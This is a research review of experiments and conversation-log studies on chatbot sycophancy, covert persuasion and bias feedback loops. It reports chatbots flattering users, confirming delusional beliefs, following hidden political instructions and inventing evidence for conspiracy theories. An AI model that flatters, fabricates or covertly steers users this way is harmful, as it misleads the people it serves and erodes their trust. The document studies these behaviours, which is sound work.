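If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, companies have a commercial reason to supply them. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people trusted the approving chatbot more than the disapproving one and were 13% more willing to return to it. This is unsurprising, since the disapproving chatbot had called their behaviour unjustified for eight rounds. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. About 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

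People may also fail to notice the flattery. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to write down their impressions, 7% of those with the approving chatbot called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those with the disapproving one. Someone who mistakes a chatbot's repetition of their own view for a neutral opinion is projecting, and has little reason to seek a second opinion.

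Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which already leaned towards the user's side. The difference may be due to the subject, since someone deciding how to invest money has more use for a counterargument than someone upset about a friend. Or people may like some agreement but find more of it grating, in which case ordinary chatbots may be close to the level users like best. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

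## Experiments with chatbots that push their own view

In several experiments, chatbots with a view of their own gave users new views. A chatbot that only agrees can't do this, though it can strengthen a view the user already leans towards. In some of the experiments the chatbot passed on a slant, and in others it corrected a mistake.

### How a small human bias grew and came back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a machine and back. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on these answers.

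A new group judged some sets alone and then 300 more with the classifier. For each of those 300, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the classifier. The table counts only the new group's first answers, given before they saw the classifier's or another person's, so simple copying can't explain the rise.

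| Share of sets judged "more sad" (correct answer: 50%) | Classifier in the middle | People in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53% | 53% |
| Classifier or people who learned from the first group | 65% | 55% |
| New group, alone | 50% | 51% |
| New group, average while seeing the others' answers | 56% | 51% |

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable. The first group had judged only 63% of sets correctly. When a picture gives little clue to the answer, a program makes the fewest mistakes by guessing whichever answer is more common. The classifier called every set "more sad" when it was trained on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", but it had a bias of only 3 points when it was trained on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad". A chatbot that gives everyone the most common answer to a question that divides people would exaggerate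 for a similar reason. Santurkar and colleagues saw something like this in one of their models.

The classifier amplified the first group's bias, and the new group learned most of that increase without adding to it. In their last block of trials, they called 61% of sets "more sad", compared with 53% for the first group and 65% for the classifier. People's respect for the machine also contributed. When Glickman and Sharot presented the classifier as another person, the share in the last block reached only 55%.

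Machines can make people more accurate in the same way. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm whose estimates were 25 percentage points too high raised their estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had equal influence.

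A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. After looking at these pictures, people picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of their choices, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

None of these systems was a chatbot. Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once in the face experiment, without training a second classifier on the new group's answers. They also did not test how long the learned bias lasted.

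### Chatbots with hidden political instructions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots pass on bias in conversation. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5 about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. One version of the chatbot was neutral. The others had hidden instructions, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" (quoted in Petrova, 2025, *Just a few chats with a biased AI*).

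Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative chatbot multiplied Democrats' odds of a larger conservative shift by about 2.7 on topics that conservatives usually support. On topics that liberals usually support, it multiplied these odds by about four in both parties.

The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on the liberal topics, because the neutral one had already moved participants from both parties toward the liberal position. GPT-3.5 may have had a liberal slant by default. Another possible explanation is that people liked what they learned. One of the topics was the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife, and people may have supported the law once they knew what it did. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every participant talked to a chatbot.

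In a second task, participants played a city mayor, divided money among four services and showed the chatbot their plan. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and 2.7% out of welfare, mostly to veterans and public safety. After talking to the liberal one, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6% of the budget and gave 5.0% more to education. The largest budget shifts in each party came after talking to a chatbot on the other side, which contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that people shifted even more when the chatbot shared their politics.

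The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative chatbot emphasised the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one emphasised fairness. About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant. They shifted about as much as those who didn't, though the study was too small to rule out that recognising the slant gave some protection.

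### Slanted suggestions and summaries

A slant can also reach people who never asked a chatbot for its view. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. In total, 2,582 people wrote short essays on disputed questions. For some of them, a language model kept suggesting how to continue, always in favour of one side, and they could press the tab key to accept a suggestion. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the model suggested continuing with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

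On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side than people who wrote alone. In the second experiment, the researchers had also measured opinions weeks earlier, and only the people who saw suggestions had changed their opinions. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

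One group in the first experiment read a list of the model's arguments before writing and saw no suggestions. Their views shifted less, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect. People who saw suggestions may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, or one side's arguments may have been fresher in their minds. The second explanation fits better with the finding that even the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions shifted their views. However, the suggestions may also have influenced what they typed themselves.

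Members of the same team found a similar result in an earlier experiment, which Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and those with a slanted writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

In all these political experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested a model's ordinary output. In this study, 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

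| Source of the summaries | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

Compared with Wikipedia's, GPT-4o's default summaries therefore moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones did. The difference of 0.1 points is small, and it was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The default summaries may also not be slanted at all if Wikipedia's articles lean slightly to the right of a neutral account. The liberal framing moved all three groups, but the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

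### Arguing against conspiracy theories, and for them

The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then debated it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Most earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had small to moderate effects.

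Two later studies tested whether it matters that the debater is a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the debates worked equally well when people thought they were talking to a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used theories about COVID-19, because few people today have much at stake in the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the most popular topic in the 2024 experiment. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points out of 100 when the chatbot was labelled as AI and by about 13 when it posed as a human, while it rose by 1 point in the control group.

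Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to help, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. Still, an AI label made people more open to influence when they judged faces and less open when they argued about COVID-19. People may trust a machine more to interpret pictures than to correct their views on their health.

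A debate with a chatbot might lower false beliefs because the truth has better arguments, or because a fluent chatbot can argue convincingly for anything. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by having models argue both for and against conspiracy theories. Participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and in the first experiment their belief in it started at an average of 55 out of 100. The researchers used three versions of GPT-4o, each in a separate experiment with 800 to 1,100 people.

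| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after it argued for the theory | Change after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

On average, the first two versions were not clearly more persuasive when they argued against a false theory than when they argued for it. When told to argue for a theory, the standard model did so in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards made little difference. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99% sure after the standard model supplied invented evidence.

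Arguing against a theory worked better on some other measures. It moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. It also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing in favour had little. When a second chatbot corrected the false claims, the people misled by the first version ended up about 6 points below where they had started, and the chemtrails participant finished at 10%.

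Instructing the model to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead users by about two-thirds but only slightly reduced its ability to correct them. A likely reason is that chatbots rely heavily on evidence to persuade. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which chatbots often outperformed professional debaters on political issues, and note that chatbots change minds by making many factual claims. With fewer made-up claims to use, a chatbot has a weaker case for a false theory. The remaining 4.6 points may come partly from true but one-sided facts, which also misled users in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

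Participants rated the chatbot that argued for their theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, and did not find it more biased. They had picked theories they half believed, so its arguments may have felt like agreement. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories, so results from GPT-4o don't show how readily today's chatbots would mislead people.

### DeliberationBench

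Most political questions have no answer that a fact-checker could confirm, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares a chatbot's influence with that of a fair discussion among people. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

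Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The models' only instruction in the policy chats was not to reveal their name or maker, so they were close to everyday chatbots.

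Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it did in the polls. The travel chats showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, whereas the chats left it almost unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of views fell in the polls and rose slightly after the chats, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

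A chatbot can move all its users' opinions in the same direction and still leave them further apart. Suppose a tenant and her landlord talk to the same chatbot about rent caps. Her support rises from 60 to 68 out of 100, and the landlord's rises from 30 to 32. Their average has risen from 45 to 50, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 36. The chatbot's own view could explain the higher average, and its agreement with each user could explain the wider gap. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason for their result but did not test it. Another possible reason is that people in a private chat, unlike those in a deliberative poll, don't meet opponents.

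These results make it doubtful that standard chatbots moderate political views in general. Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, but mostly on decisions outside politics. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes.

A match with the polls also does not prove that the influence was good. It shows which way people's views changed, not why, and a chatbot that gave people better information than the poll's organisers did would score worse. In addition, more than half of the 65 proposals were about chatbots themselves, and views on that subject may have changed since the 2023 poll.

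### When chatbots echo users and when they move them

Instructions to the chatbot made the largest difference. GPT-4o raised or lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points depending on which side the researchers assigned it, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments it approved or disapproved of users as instructed. Without such instructions, its effects depend more on the question and what the user types.

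When a question has a factual answer, a model that keeps to the evidence is less likely to echo a mistaken user. The models that Adas and colleagues tested seldom agreed with people who denied basic facts. On questions of value, evidence does not limit the model's answer in this way, so the answer can reflect either the model's default leaning or the user's view.

A chatbot cannot echo an opinion that the user has not stated. In Fisher and colleagues' first task, 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was, much as they would with a search engine, and their first impression then came from the chatbot's slanted answers. In the budget task, participants showed the chatbot their plan first, but it still swayed them because its hidden instructions favoured one side.

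In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) separately estimated three influences on dialogues between AI models about 12 questions: a model's default stance, its tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contained, and the position that opened the conversation. No people took part, but the same method could show how much of a chatbot's answer to a user repeats what the user said.

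In these experiments, the researchers chose the chatbot, its instructions and usually the topic. Outside them, someone convinced that COVID-19 was a plot might never ask a chatbot to argue with her, and she could close the window if it did. She might instead ask for evidence for her own view, which most chatbots will supply. The debunking experiments therefore show what a correction can do once a person has agreed to hear it, and they probably overstate how much chatbots change the minds of believers who use them as they please. Autocomplete, by contrast, reaches people who only wanted help with their writing.

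### How large the effects are and how long they last

The experiments used different scales, so the table gives each shift as a percentage of the distance from one end of the scale to the other.

| What people read or discussed | Average shift |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's default history summaries, compared with Wikipedia | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o's liberal history summaries, compared with Wikipedia | 5% |
| Arguments against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory from a labelled AI, compared with a control group | 8% |
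| Slanted autocomplete, compared with writing alone | About 12% |
| Standard GPT-4o arguing for a conspiracy theory, before and after | 12% |
| Standard GPT-4o arguing against a conspiracy theory, before and after | 13% |

The only slant that nobody had requested had the smallest effect. Part of the difference may be due to the method, since reading a summary is less engaging than a debate, and many of the larger effects came from people who had not made up their minds. Still, results from deliberately slanted chatbots may not apply to ordinary ones. A small effect can still matter if it reaches millions of people. Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

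Researchers took nearly all of these measurements within minutes of the exposure. The main exception is the 2024 debunking experiment, which followed up after two months. Comparable evidence on false beliefs is hard to collect because researchers who mislead participants have a duty to correct them before they leave. Costello and colleagues did this immediately, so nobody knows how long their participants would otherwise have believed what GPT-4o told them.

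## Finding reflected bias in records of real conversations

Records of real conversations show what people ask a chatbot when nobody has set them a task, and can show how often its replies match their views. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot was responding to those views or would have given anyone the same answer.

### Where the records come from

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the best-known public collection, WildChat, by offering free use of ChatGPT's models on a public website to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Their first release contained about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. The largest groups of users were in the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%).

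The site did not require an account, which probably attracted some people more than others. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that these people may have had low incomes, lived in countries that ban ChatGPT, or wanted to test the model's limits with explicit or prohibited requests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Software also generated many of WildChat's later "conversations" by repeatedly sending a single template, for jobs such as translation.

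Every other kind of record leaves people out too:

| Record | How conversations get in | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People accept publication in return for free use | People who use their own accounts, and any effect of a chatbot's memory |
| LMSYS-Chat | People try out models on a comparison website | Everyday use, and users' locations |
| ShareChat | Users create a public link to a chat | Chats that people prefer to keep private |
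| Company records | A company samples its own traffic | Users of other chatbots, and any check by outsiders |
| Donated chats | Volunteers hand over or record their chats | People who decline or whom the researchers do not recruit |

Companies have the largest records but restrict who can read them. Anthropic's researchers use a system called Clio, in which language models read each conversation, note features such as its topic, leave out private details and group similar conversations. The researchers see only totals and summaries, which protects users but means that nobody can reread a puzzling conversation to check its label. Donated chats allow closer study of fewer people, such as the 38 students whose chats Jain and colleagues replayed, or the 19 people in Mehta and colleagues' study of delusional conversations.

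Users rarely state political opinions in these records. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to search 4.3 million conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and ShareChat for political content, defined broadly enough to include help with official forms. In WildChat, 3.3% of conversations had political content, and 8.2% of those contained an explicit opinion from the user, which is about one in 370 of all WildChat conversations. The same calculation gives one in 19 for ShareChat, probably because people like to share chats in which they take a position. Estimates of how common opinions are can therefore differ by a factor of almost 20 depending on the records used.

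### How to measure agreement

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot's answers on rent caps follow its users' opinions. The studies in this section each use one or more parts of the following method:

1. **Identify the user's stance from what she wrote before the reply.** If the chatbot persuades her, she will agree with it by the end. A label based on the whole transcript would then make it look as if the chatbot had agreed with her.
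2. **Label the stance of the reply without looking at hers**, as in blinded coding.
3. **Calculate how often the two stances match.**
4. **Subtract the agreement expected if the model ignored its users.**
5. **Replay the conversation with her stance removed, and again with it reversed.**
6. **Check the labels against human judgment**, if a model judge produced them.

Many measurements stop at the third step. For example, Conlon and Schwardmann had Claude Sonnet 4 read whole transcripts and rate from 1 to 9 how far the chatbot agreed with the participant's stated position. The average rating was above the midpoint of 5, but some of that agreement would have occurred whatever the participant thought.

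The fourth step needs only simple arithmetic. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 users who state an opinion on rent caps, 600 are in favour and 400 are against. The chatbot supports caps in 80% of its replies to supporters and 40% of its replies to opponents.

| | Replies for caps | Replies against caps | Replies that agree with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 users in favour | 480 | 120 | 480 |
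| 400 users against | 160 | 240 | 240 |
| All 1,000 | 640 | 360 | 720 |

Raw agreement is 72%, but this overstates the flattery because the chatbot supports caps in 64% of all its replies. If it did so at that rate whatever the user's view, it would agree with 64% of the 600 supporters (384 people) and 36% of the 400 opponents (144 people), for a total of 528 people, or 52.8%. The excess is therefore 72 − 52.8 = 19.2 percentage points.

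The size of the excess also depends on who uses the chatbot. If q is the share of users in favour, and a and b are the rates at which the chatbot supports caps for supporters and opponents, then

excess agreement = 2 × q × (1 − q) × (a − b)

With the figures above, the excess is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.192, or 19.2 points. If 95% of users favoured caps and the chatbot behaved the same way, the excess would be 3.8 points. The gap between the two groups, a − b, would still be 40 points, so it is the better figure for comparing chatbots whose users differ.

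### Why topic and wording matter

Even the 40-point gap doesn't prove that the chatbot responded to users' opinions, because supporters and opponents of rent caps tend to ask different questions. Suppose most supporters ask how to protect tenants from sudden rent rises, while most opponents ask why so few homes are being built. Suppose also that the chatbot supports caps in 85% of its replies to the first question and 35% of its replies to the second, whoever is asking.

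| Question | Users in favour | Users against | Replies for caps, in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can tenants be protected? | 540 | 40 | 85% |
| Why are so few homes being built? | 60 | 360 | 35% |

Supporters receive 459 + 21 = 480 replies in favour of caps, and opponents receive 34 + 126 = 160. These are the same totals as before, with the same excess of 19.2 points, yet this chatbot ignores its users' opinions. Comparing only people who asked the same question would reveal this, but in real records hardly any two people word a question identically.

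Replaying the messages as paired prompts, with and without the opinion, solves much of this problem. A replay might give these results:

| Replies in favour of caps | Supporters' messages | Opponents' messages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the opinion | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| With the opinion removed | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

In this case, half the gap comes from the stated opinions, and the other half from topic and wording. A chatbot can give different replies to the same message, so the researcher should replay each version several times.

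A whole conversation is harder to replay because a different first reply might have led the user to write a different second message, as Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. Researchers therefore usually replay only an opening question. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) took 1,019 political conversations from real ChatGPT users and sent each user's first substantive question to five other models. This works well for comparing the models' own leanings, but it misses opinions that users reveal later.

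Deleting a stated opinion may also leave other clues to it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used 7,500 scripted conversations in which an imaginary user revealed her views over several messages. The chatbots then placed her on a political scale from 0 to 10. On the three topics with five levels of opinion, every chatbot ranked the levels correctly. So a chatbot may still respond to a user's politics after a researcher removes her most explicit sentence.

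Errors by the model judge can distort the results in either direction. If it mislabels one reply in ten at random, a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 32. If it tends to label replies as matching the user's views even when they don't, it can create a gap where none exists. Zu compared model and human labels for 3,000 messages. The labels matched for 85% of messages on whether the message was political, but for only 64% on what the user was trying to do. For users' economic views, Zu reports a correlation of 0.71 between two models' labels, which would not reveal a mistake that both models make.

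### Values that Claude returned to its users

The largest study of mirroring in real use concerns values, such as honesty or efficiency. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Clio to analyse 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgment than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values that each side expressed. It counted a user's values only if the user stated them outright, but counted Claude's values even if its advice only implied them.

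Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of these conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. In most of the others, the user had expressed no clear values. Huang and colleagues use the term *value mirroring* for cases where the user and Claude express the same value. When the user expressed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of conversations where Claude was supportive and 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's values, but in only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. This difference partly follows from how the categories are defined, since Claude is unlikely to express the same values that it is strongly resisting.

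The 20.1% is also a raw rate, so it includes mirroring that would occur by chance. Claude expressed "clarity" in 16.6% of conversations and "authenticity" in 6.0%. If it ignored its users' values, someone who asked for clarity would still get it back about 17% of the time. The researchers did compare particular pairs of values with chance, and found that users who valued authenticity received it significantly more often than expected, so some of the mirroring is a real response to the user.

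Much of this mirroring may also be good service. Users most often mentioned authenticity when they wanted marketing copy, fiction or help with their careers, and giving someone the authentic cover letter they asked for isn't flattery. Huang and colleagues leave open how much of the mirroring is sycophantic. Their method also doesn't record whether Claude or the user expressed a value first, so Claude may have introduced some values that users then repeated.

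Human reviewers found that the extracted values represented the conversations accurately 98.8% of the time. But a Claude model labelled Claude's own replies, and the researchers warn that it may be predisposed to identify helpfulness in them.

### The same message under another name

OpenAI's study of users' names, by Eloundou and colleagues, applied the replay method to 1.1 million opening messages from paying users. The newest models it covers are from 2024, so it is now a historical result. ChatGPT could store a user's name in its memory or settings, and had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers generated new replies as if each user had a typically male or female name. They also compared names associated with different racial groups.

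GPT-4o then read pairs of replies to the same message and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not tell it which reply had gone to which name. When they had told it before, it had marked almost any difference as harmful.

Some pairs look stereotyped by chance. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will have the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes:

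net rate = pairs that fit the stereotype − pairs that reverse it

In this example the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0, as it should be for a model that ignores names. The subtraction serves the same purpose as the expected agreement in the rent-cap example.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% across a random sample of messages, but it was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2%. Every other model had a rate below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies for any group.

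Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, seems to have reduced this bias. Across four models and several tasks, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times greater before this stage than after it. Training on human ratings can therefore reduce one bias even if it encourages another, such as agreement with the user. But Hofmann and colleagues, who studied dialect, found that such training hid racial prejudice more than it removed it.

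The model judge was much more reliable for some stereotypes than for others. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.75 for stereotypes about Asian people, 0.67 for those about Black people and 0.34 for those about Hispanic people. Low measured rates of racial bias are therefore less reassuring than low measured rates of gender bias.

Each pair of replies answered the same message, so the study also excluded any bias from differences in how men and women write or what they ask about. It tested whether ChatGPT applied society's stereotypes to its users, not whether it adopted their opinions.

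### Political positions in real debates

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reconstructed conversations from Debate.org, a debating website, and found that how readily language models adopted a user's position depended on the user's political orientation. The pattern appeared across several families of models and remained in controlled experiments that varied users' positions separately from their political orientation.

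An average rate of agreement can hide the fact that a model gives way easily to one political camp and rarely to another. When researchers adapted models using different political material, the ranking of camps by how easily the models gave way to them could change substantially, so this ranking is unlikely to be a fixed feature of language models.

### Conversations that could mislead the user

Agreement matters most when the user is wrong about something important. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They measured what they call *disempowerment potential*, which takes three forms:

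- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot, for example by asking whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages for her.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion counted as severe if Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied made-up information. Severe reality distortion was the most common severe form, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers calculate that at that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

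The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

In the moderate and severe cases of reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, such as giving exact odds for something nobody can know. Outright invention was rare. Typically, a user looked for confirmation, received it, built on it and returned for more. In some conversations, Claude responded to claims of surveillance or divine identity with words like "CONFIRMED". In most of the groups Clio identified, the conversations became more extreme as they went on. This pattern resembles the feedback loop in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, where a chatbot could also strengthen false beliefs without inventing anything.

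Among chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training a chatbot directly on such ratings might therefore encourage the problem. In a separate test, however, a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither favoured nor discouraged such replies much.

Disempowerment potential also rose in the rated chats between late 2024 and late 2025, for unclear reasons. A change in the mix of subjects doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also went up within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to reveal personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

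The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's labels were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this counts "severe" and "moderate" as a match. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly marked just 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it marked as severe. On the other hand, an initial filter missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations.

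The labelling model also had only the user's side of the story. If Claude agreed that someone's partner was manipulative, the transcript could not show whether the partner really was. The researchers did not rerun the conversations without the user's beliefs, so the results show how often agreement looked harmful but not how much of that agreement the user's beliefs caused.

### The lock-in hypothesis

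A bias could also grow across a society. Models learn opinions from people, repeat them to users and then learn from text or ratings that those users produce. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could leave a population with false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

In their mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each round has three steps:

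1. Every user makes a new measurement, which contains some random error.
2. The chatbot combines the users' current estimates, giving each a weight of λ₁.
3. Each user combines her own measurements with the chatbot's estimate, giving it a weight of λ₂.

The users treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The chatbot then takes in their revised estimates and repeats them to users, so the whole population projects its own beliefs onto the chatbot.

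Whether the error grows depends on how much confidence returns to the group each time. One unit of a user's confidence becomes λ₁ units in the chatbot and λ₁λ₂ units in each of the N − 1 users, so the total returned is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this is 1 or less, the estimates settle on the truth. If it is more than 1, the recycled opinions grow exponentially while new measurements add up at a steady rate, so the errors in early measurements never average out.

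| Users | λ₁ | λ₂ | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | Estimates reach the truth |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Estimates reach the truth, but slowly and with too much confidence |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.21 | Estimates settle on a wrong value |

People usually give each voice less weight in a larger group, so having millions of users may not make the condition easy to meet. If the chatbot gives each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), all the users together count as much as one person. Lock-in then requires λ₂ > 1, which means that users must trust the chatbot more than themselves. The "wrong value" in the theorem could also be very close to the truth, since it means any value other than the exact truth. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and knowledge that AI systems gain without people, would work against lock-in.

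They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. Each simulated person consulted another copy that could see everyone's views, but took it for an expert. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, no real people took part, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert.

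### The test of lock-in on WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the loop in real conversations from WildChat. They reasoned that if it exists, the ideas in users' messages should become less diverse over time, and the decline should speed up whenever the site switched to a GPT version trained on newer human data.

They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general ideas near the top and specific ones at the ends of the branches. Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, is higher when randomly chosen concepts sit farther apart in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

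On the main measure, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. The prediction about new versions had more support, since the trend turned downward at all three switches. But for the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of six measures showed a significant decline, and one moved in the opposite direction. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after switches, but only two of the declines were significant.

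One problem is that the test measures which ideas people mention rather than what they believe. Two users on opposite sides of the abortion debate may mention the same concepts. Someone who starts using ChatGPT for recipes as well as politics counts as more "diverse" without changing any opinion.

WildChat's users and their tasks also changed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that text generation grew from 23% to 55% of tasks, while simple factual questions fell from 32% to 17%. A shift this large could change the diversity of messages on its own. They also found heavy users and automated traffic, which is hard to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' description of the data as free of self-selection bias. Qiu and colleagues did, however, remove nearly 98,000 repetitive conversations.

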